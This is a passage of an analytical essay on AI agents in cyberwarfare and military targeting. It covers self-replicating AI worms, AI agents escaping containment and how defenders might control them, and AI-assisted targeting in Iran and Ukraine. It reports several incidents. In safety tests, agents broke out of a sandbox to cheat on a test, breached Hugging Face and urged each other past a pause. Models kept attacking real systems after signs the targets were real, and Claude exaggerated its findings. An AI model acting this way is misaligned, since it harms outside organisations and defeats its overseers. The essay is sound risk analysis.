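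These cases strongly support the claim that software can travel further than a state intends, but they do not support the claim that nobody could stop it. A researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread within hours by triggering an off switch in its code, and companies could protect themselves by installing an existing update. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that older worms relied on flaws chosen in advance, so repairing those flaws stops them.

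To find out whether AI removes this weakness, Guan and colleagues built a worm that works out a new approach for each machine it reaches. It runs on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and uses the computing power of infected machines, so no AI company can cut it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm copied itself to about 20 of them, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

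However, the network was deliberately vulnerable, and Guan's team included safeguards to contain the worm and did not try to make it stealthy. Fixing flaws and dividing networks into sections would still interrupt its spread.

### Would it work, and would anyone notice?

One objection is that AI agents are too fragile to run for long without people. They make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and an enemy could feed them false information, so an agent left alone might get stuck or attack the wrong target. Dubber and Lazar reply that networks are easier to interpret than battlefields. Computers exchange data in standard, labelled formats, so a program doesn't have to decide whether a blurry shape is a tank or a tractor.

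This reply works well for movement between machines but less well for understanding what those machines do. An agent could read every message in a network and still not realise that a server supports a hospital. Fragility may also make the danger worse. An agent that breaks down completely is harmless, but Dubber and Lazar fear one that keeps spreading while it misjudges its targets.

The objection has also weakened since they answered it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. The test contained no planted flaw. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

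Another objection is that AI models are large, so the traffic from copying them would reveal the agent. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations without anyone noticing in time. They also expect an agent to install full copies of itself only where there is spare computing power, and to leave much smaller programs elsewhere.

Small models are also becoming more capable. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe tests at Anthropic of whether a model could copy itself onto cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes combining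 them. Larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match them by the end of 2026. In 2025, Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and others at the AI Security Institute tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

An escaped AI agent would probably have to give up some ability to stay hidden. Few people would look for one in an oven, but an oven can run only a weak, slow agent. The most capable models need expensive chips, mostly found in data centres, whose owners watch their electricity bills and have staff who can investigate. An agent could spread its work over many small devices, but Dubber and Lazar concede that slow connections between them would hurt its performance.

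### Could states agree not to build one?

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work. Cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and they give small states unusual leverage. Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban, because a state that reveals the flaws its weapons exploit makes those weapons useless. Code also leaks, as when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and WannaCry and NotPetya used them. Dubber and Lazar fear that a ban would do nothing about criminals and rogue states while making everyone else complacent.

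The spread of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool released in July 2026, suggests that code is hard to recall once it is public. ARTEX was meant to help organisations test their own defences, but attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The website that hosted the code took it down on 8 October. A search covering June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to legitimate researchers rather than attackers.

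But ARTEX was public from the start, and a government can keep its own most advanced agents secret. Rival states could also make a narrower promise, for example that no agent may attack a power grid without a person's approval. This could be useful even if some actors ignored it and nobody could inspect compliance directly, because fewer well-funded programmes might then build agents designed to act alone. Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and researchers to think carefully before publishing the most dangerous tools.

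### Is persistence enough for a catastrophe?

An agent that nobody can remove does not necessarily do great harm. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers. It was still present on some of them more than a decade later, but by then it was mostly a nuisance.

A simple calculation shows the difference between controlling an agent and eradicating it. Zhou and Freeman think a self-copying model on household devices might take days to double in number. Suppose it takes three days, so that the number of infected devices grows by 26% a day if nobody intervenes. If defenders clean a share *c* of the infected devices each day, the number is multiplied daily by

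1.26 × (1 − *c*)

The infection shrinks whenever *c* is above about 21%. If defenders keep *c* at 25%, an outbreak on a million devices halves roughly every twelve days, but takes eight months to fall to a single device. If they stop after four months, about 1,100 devices are still infected, and the agent can spread back to a million within a month.

The figures are illustrative, and they assume that neither side changes its methods. A more adaptable agent could reinfect devices in new ways, while defenders could automate the cleaning. Still, defenders could keep the number of infected devices low long before they could be sure the agent was gone. That work would be expensive and might never end, but many societies already control diseases they haven't eradicated in this way.

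To cause a catastrophe, the agent would also have to reach the equipment that controls electricity, water or fuel, and do damage faster than people could repair it. Infecting a million television boxes wouldn't give it control of a power station. Dubber and Lazar implicitly accept this when they advise governments to divide up critical networks, keep manual controls and store essential records on paper. If utilities followed this advice, an agent could survive on the internet for years without cutting off anyone's water for long. Many haven't followed it, usually because of the cost.

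The NCSC thinks defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them, Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. It also says defenders could waste that advantage. Britain is spending £60 million on the first phase of a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks.

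The agent would also need a reason to keep attacking. Many agents would not have one. An agent sent to disable a particular radar network, for example, would have nothing left to do once it succeeded. The most dangerous design would be a cyber dead hand, which would retaliate if it lost contact with its government because it would treat the loss as a sign of enemy attack. A fault could also cut off contact, so losing control of the agent could trigger the retaliation.

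Dubber and Lazar criticise writers on superintelligence for relying on a series of conditional probabilities, but their own argument relies on one too. A state must build the agent and lose control of it, and then the agent must survive, reach critical systems and damage them faster than people can repair them. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. Dubber and Lazar give no estimate, but they show that several of the steps need less advanced technology than a takeover by a superintelligence, so a government can start work on them now.

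An agent could also cause a disaster indirectly if a nuclear power discovered it in a sensitive network and mistook it for the start of an attack.

### Who directs today's attacks

People direct the known attacks, although they leave more and more of the work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each operation.

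In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets, approved the move from preparation to break-in, and decided what data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. The share of work done by AI is a poor measure of control, since a general can direct a battle with a few orders while doing almost none of the fighting. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, published by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, nevertheless presents the campaign as a complete change in cyberwarfare. The campaign was also espionage, so it provided no evidence about attacks meant to destroy.

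Attacks of this kind were common a year later. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Their activity was also noisy, so it was easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. For now, this supports the objection about detection.

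The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning about hacking campaigns that had been targeting governments, police forces, critical infrastructure and others worldwide since at least October. It attributed them to "SI-enabled" hackers. SI stands for "super intelligence", which the bureau uses to mean all artificial intelligence because of an order from the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name any victims or culprits or say how many incidents there had been.

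Other investigators have linked some of the attacks to China. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an operation whose AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike described a separate campaign by a China-based group, which targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine.

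According to The Hacker News, people chose the targets and oversaw the agents in all the documented campaigns. That oversight must sometimes have been loose, because nobody could have considered each of 2,250 sign-in attempts individually. The hackers probably supervised the agents without approving each action. The campaigns support Dubber and Lazar's view that states will adopt these tools quickly, but they don't show that any state has lost control of one.

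### Agents that nobody directed

The clearest cases of AI agents attacking real systems without instructions come from safety tests at AI companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of several models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed".

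The agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no plan to escape or seize power. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. They looked for the answers on other companies' computers and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed it wouldn't be accepted, so they gained nothing from much of the break-in.

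This is close to the mechanism that Dubber and Lazar found missing from writing on AI safety. The agents pursued an ordinary goal so persistently that they attacked an organisation unconnected to the task. The incident also offers some evidence on the objections. The agents were capable enough to find several previously unknown flaws, but they also got in each other's way. When one stopped because an action seemed unauthorised, another sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents first reached the internet in late May, during training, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the alert that exposed the full activity did not come until 19 July. OpenAI could then shut down the test and lock away the main model. The agents had not become a scattered, self-repairing network that would be hard to remove.

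Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In one case, malicious code that Claude had published for an imaginary target ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model had not known about. NotPetya also spread beyond its intended targets, on a much larger scale.

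When signs appeared that the targets were real, the oldest of the three models carried on, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that the targets were simulated, and the newest stopped. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in its first search and found it only when it examined more records.

Agents may also start copying software without being asked. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program in different languages. Because their tasks conflicted, they used self-replicating malware against one another. This result makes it more plausible that replication could result from an ordinary assignment, although malware that copies itself is much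 simpler than an agent that copies its whole model.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes the danger of people deliberately releasing an AI worm from the danger of an agent replicating on its own initiative. A military agent could pose both dangers if a government released it deliberately and it then exceeded its orders. No public evidence shows that this has happened. States have used AI agents under human direction. Agents have acted without direction only in company tests, and the adaptive worm spread only on a laboratory network.

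The lack of public cases is only modestly reassuring, because governments keep their cyber operations secret. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which published their failures, took weeks or months to discover them. A military programme that lost track of an agent would have strong reasons to keep that secret, especially if the agent was inside a rival's power grid.

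## How much do people decide in today's AI-assisted wars?

People still order most attacks in current wars, but software increasingly determines which targets they consider and how quickly they receive the next one. American forces used AI to find and rank targets during the 2026 war against Iran. This was a decision-support system, so a person formally approved what it proposed. In July 2026, a Russian drone reportedly picked its own target in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was an autonomous weapon for at least the last part of its flight, when nobody could have stopped it.

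### From sensor to strike

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. In Iran it collected information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It then combined the information so analysts didn't have to compare a radar signal in one database with a photograph in another.

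A proposed target still has to pass through several offices, some of which Defense One (2026) describes. A "weaponeer" matches the target with an available munition, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike. Planners turn the list of targets into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders that tell air units what to attack. Any of these people can object. The weaponeer might find that every available bomb would also destroy the clinic next door, or the lawyer might warn that too many civilians would die. A pilot who sees a bus pull up can also hold fire at the last moment, but a cruise missile has no pilot to make that decision.

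With an autonomous weapon, people make all their decisions before the target is selected. Programmers train the software to recognise certain objects, a crew chooses where to send the weapon, and the software picks which object to attack when the weapon arrives. If a family has stopped at the site in the meantime, nobody is watching to call off the attack.

| | Decision support | Autonomous weapon |
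|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Commanders decide what kinds of target matter | Programmers decide what the software recognises, and a crew chooses the area |
| Finding the target | Software proposes it and analysts can check it | The weapon's software finds it on arrival |
| Approval | The weaponeer, lawyer, planners and commander can each object | Nobody sees the target |
| Last chance to refuse | Usually the moment of firing | The launch, before anyone knows the exact target |

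### Targeting in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. In November Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that the Americans had engaged "as many as 1,000 targets per day", according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026).

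The figure of 1,000 a day describes the peak. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. The White House later claimed more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. None of these figures shows how many targets the software proposed or how many of them people rejected. The rejection rate would be a much better measure of human control than the number of strikes.

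Maven also reduces the number of people involved. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in an earlier demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a team of 20 used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A much smaller team has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Any of the 2,000 might have noticed, even though most of them presumably weren't there to question targets.

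On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile apparently hit a girls' elementary school. Many people on social media suspected that AI had chosen the target. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a *New York Times* report that military investigators blamed human error instead. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied outdated coordinates. Defense One nevertheless takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can check it.

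Both explanations could be right, since a person can leave a record out of date and a hurried reviewer can then fail to catch it. But the case doesn't show that a slower process would have saved the school. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check the underlying record. In 1999 American planners, working much more slowly and without modern AI, mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. They had the correct street address of a Yugoslav arms agency but used a flawed method to place it on the map, and their databases didn't show that the embassy had moved to the spot they picked.

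### How long each target gets

The military hasn't said how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that *R* people review *N* targets a day, that each of them spends ten hours on it, and that each target needs one review. The time available for each target, in minutes, is

600 × *R* / *N*

With 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets, this comes to 12 minutes per target. The table shows how that time changes with the number of reviewers and the pace of the war.

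| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| 5 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour | Nearly 3 hours |

Twelve minutes may be enough to confirm that a target is still a runway, but it is probably too short to find out who lives in a house. The time available for review also depends more on the scarcest specialists than on the average. If there are 20 analysts but only five lawyers, and every target needs a lawyer's opinion, each target gets three minutes of legal review however thorough the analysts are. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets would have 36 seconds for each, without a break.

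Many targets probably got more review time than the calculation suggests, because it leaves out review done before the war. Armed forces prepare files on fixed sites such as air bases years in advance, and a commander can approve a group of related targets together. Early reviews are also the most likely to be out of date, as the school's coordinates apparently were. Mobile targets, such as missile launchers on trucks, can't be prepared in advance and may leave only minutes for a decision.

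### Automation bias and the rubber stamp

Even reviewers with enough time can make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to trust computers too much. They may overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it, or follow a bad recommendation even though they have the information to see that it is wrong.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, and half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly only about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though other instruments contradicted it and the researchers had described those instruments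 as completely reliable.

Professionals make the same errors as students in a simulator. In a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that some pilots remembered seeing evidence for a computer's warning when there had been none. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. A military could reduce the bias by holding reviewers personally accountable for the targets they approve, though this is harder if ten people share the approval.

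Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the rates may not apply to soldiers. But the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more confident in a system without making them better at spotting its errors.

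Automation bias has probably killed people in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Kuwait and Iraq, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A Pentagon advisory panel later wrote that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. People can also make the opposite mistake. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board because they believed it was diving to attack, although their ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

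Critics argue that human approval has become a rubber stamp in today's wars, a phrase that Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* applies to the Iran campaign. Speaking to AFP, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that people use their own judgement rather than simply approve whatever the machine recommends. The most specific evidence comes from an earlier war, in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

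The American military says that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, which helps leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, acknowledges that supporters of the technology also expect better accuracy and fewer casualties, before setting out the dangers.

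The critics mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but they doubt that the person considers the target carefully enough to refuse. Cooper's statement does not address that doubt. If 1,000 targets are proposed each day and 1% are wrong, reviewers have to find ten mistakes among 990 correct proposals. If they miss 41% of the mistakes, the rate at which the students with the computer aid missed problems, about four mistaken attacks go ahead each day. At 3%, the rate for students without the aid, there would be about one mistaken attack every three days.

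A military could test how carefully its reviewers check targets by inserting false ones during exercises, and publish how many the reviewers caught. Airport security services do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures to test whether screeners are still paying attention. Without such evidence, outsiders have little basis for judging whether approval is careful or a formality.

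### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that the drone had been flying without human guidance (evidence summarised in Meduza's *NYT*, 2026). It was one of about six Molniyas, a cheap Russian model. None of them transmitted radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for communicating with a crew. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars.

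The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it chose a target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without any contact with its crew. The software is better evidence that it did. Ukrainian officials said the computer wasn't encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of objects it could recognise and attack. A crew apparently programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software looked for a target such as a propane tank.

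The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station it was meant to hit and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). So the software doesn't seem to have mistaken the three people killed for a tank, and their deaths are better evidence of poor flying than of software selecting civilians as targets. A pilot with a video link might have flown around the building or turned away. But people had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and a more accurate drone could have killed more people there.

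Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The *Times* did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone using an autonomous system killing civilians.

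Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed account of a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, in which drones switched to "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. According to its former defence minister, Ukraine has also tested software in Crimea that selects targets by itself. Until now, the Ukrainian and Russian armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that a person has picked. This usually matters most in the last seconds of a flight, when jamming can cut the radio link. Jamming also gives both armies a reason to let drones choose targets themselves.

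### What national rules demand

The American rule is the loosest of the well-known ones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must review many of the weapons before development and again before use. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that picks its own targets. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, but the word "appropriate" leaves room for that to change.

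France bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and says a person must remain in the decision-making loop. It permits "partially autonomous" systems under the "appropriate control" of a military commander. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry told AFP that this control varies with the situation and with how critical the system is. The difference between the French position and the American one, which sounds much less strict, depends on where partial autonomy ends. In Zaporizhzhia, a crew chose the petrol station and programmers chose the type of object. A government that wanted to use such a drone could argue that it was only partially autonomous.

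At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made more specific pledges on the use of those weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024 covers only the decision itself.

The wording matters because of automation bias. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation ten minutes later, the order would still comply with what Biden and Xi agreed, because a human made the decision. The 2022 promise also covers the actions that inform the decision, so it would require people to be involved in the warning too, as Petrov was in 1983. It wouldn't guarantee that those people doubted the computer, and none of these pledges includes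 inspections.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, Jurist reports, and states will decide whether the instrument should be legally binding only after it is drafted.

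The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it watered down.

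The UN General Assembly could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, without consensus. Garcia warns that the major military powers might then stay out. A treaty without the United States and Russia could still create a stigma that affects them, but it wouldn't bind the armies furthest ahead.

Even a strong agreement might not have changed much about the war in Iran. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so software that only recommends targets falls outside them as long as a person approves each one. A state could in principle comply with a ban by having someone approve a target every few seconds. Rickli told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" because it left out much of the AI already on the battlefield, especially systems that generate targets. Garcia adds that governments haven't settled how the laws of war apply to decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed a political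 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but those that ignore it face no penalty.

Military cyber agents are also hard to address in talks about lethal conventional weapons. An agent that shut off a hospital's electricity could kill patients without firing anything, and its makers could say that it was not a weapon under the convention. For now, the most developed negotiations concern physical weapons that are still uncommon, while armies already use decision support every day and hackers already use agents.

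### Why compliance is hard to check

An agreement on autonomy would also be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare it with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each emitted. Experts could check the measurement, so neither side had to trust the other's word.

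Nothing comparable exists for software. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be physically identical and differ only in a program that a soldier can replace in minutes. An inspector who found the permitted version one day would know little about what the drone would do the next. Reading the code wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out what happens inside them are too immature to give conclusive evidence. Most governments would also refuse to show a rival the software in their weapons.

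The Zaporizhzhia investigators had the unusual advantages of wreckage, a design without antennas and an unencrypted computer. A state that wanted to hide what its drones could do would fit an antenna it didn't need and encrypt the software. Even so, an investigation after an attack may be more practical than inspection beforehand. Governments could agree to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike and when, and show them to a neutral body after a disputed attack. But they would have to trust that each other's records were complete, and a state that had broken the rules would be the least willing to produce them.

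Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on military AI may be premature, and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information to reduce suspicion. These measures need less verification than a ban, but they would be more useful for preventing misunderstandings than for stopping a government that intended to cheat.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

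One limit on autonomous weapons in the United States came from a supplier's contract, as no treaty was in force. The US military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

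On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. At the time, American forces were bombing Iran with the help of Maven, which included Claude, RTÉ reports. Anthropic's two prohibitions evidently didn't cover this work, because Maven proposed targets and people approved them. The company had set its limit at full autonomy, much as negotiators in Geneva do.

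The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mainly about who should set the limit. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working in the middle of an operation. Amodei argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Since American policy doesn't ban such weapons, a contract that allowed any lawful use would have let the government decide whether to use them.

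Courts have so far reached opposite conclusions, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The government's evidence for its actions was "slim", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge also blocked President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with the company.

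On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. People could die if a model stops in the middle of a battle, or if it keeps going and attacks the wrong people. The majority left it to the defence secretary to weigh such risks.

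On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained lawful under the September ruling.

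## Does the danger lie with the operators or the algorithms?

Anthropic's prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance dealt with different dangers. Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. But an AI might be very good at mass surveillance, and the danger there was what a government could do with it.

Many people think the only danger comes from the people who use AI, and that warnings about dangerous algorithms are a mistake or an excuse. Some critics make a causal claim, that people choose to build, aim and release these systems. Some make a moral claim, that only people can be responsible for what the systems do. Others make the political complaint that talk of rogue machines distracts from killing that is happening now, or the practical argument that governments should concentrate on misuse and on coping with its effects. These claims often appear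 together in one article, but they depend on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### People build, aim and release the weapons

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous when interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He said there was "not an enormous amount of choice going on there", since people had designed the drone to home in on gas, picked the petrol station and fired the drone towards it.

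Sparrow added that weapons have long had this ability. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radars by itself. An American anti-ship missile, fired towards a group of enemy vessels, targets the most valuable one, and later missiles in the same wave target the next. The Zaporizhzhia case seemed new to him because Russia had used such a drone, with a widely available chip, and civilians had died.

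*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* surveys ways in which human decisions about AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, and deliberately excludes AI that works against its operators. Its author, Samuel Martin, ranks war as the biggest threat, ahead of a permanent worldwide tyranny, which he thinks is less likely, and a gradual decay of society, which he thinks is likelier but less deadly. He admits that his scores come from intuition. Because he excludes rogue AI, his ranking can't show that people are more dangerous than machines. It does include machine error, since in one of his routes to war, automated systems miscalculate and cause an escalation nobody intended.

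Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe gave the best answer in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 Lawfare article. They noticed that people tend to sort AI dangers into misuse and accidents, which draws attention to the last step before the harm, when somebody gave a bad order or a component failed. Structural risk builds up earlier. For instance, if AI made it easier to find a country's hidden missiles, its government might put its missiles on alert for fear of losing them, even though nobody had misused AI and no machine had failed.

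The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued something similar about 1914. The great powers had planned their mobilisations around railway timetables, so a government that waited risked facing an enemy whose troops were already in position. Ministers still chose war, but the timetables put them under pressure. Other historians think Taylor exaggerated this, and their dispute shows how hard it is to measure a structural cause, even a century later.

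Weapons can also affect whether people decide to fight. *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) that Pope Leo XIV issued in May 2026, warns that autonomous weapons are becoming so easy to deploy that they make war "more 'feasible'", according to extracts published by CCJR (2026). If that is right, the technology is part of the explanation for a decision to go to war, along with the person who made it.

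Human decisions still cause nearly every attack in today's wars. But the algorithm matters too, just as a car's brakes matter even though the driver decided to set off. Human decisions also explain less of what happens as systems gain more freedom. OpenAI's staff chose to run the hacking test of July 2026, but none of them chose the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Who can be responsible for a machine's mistake?

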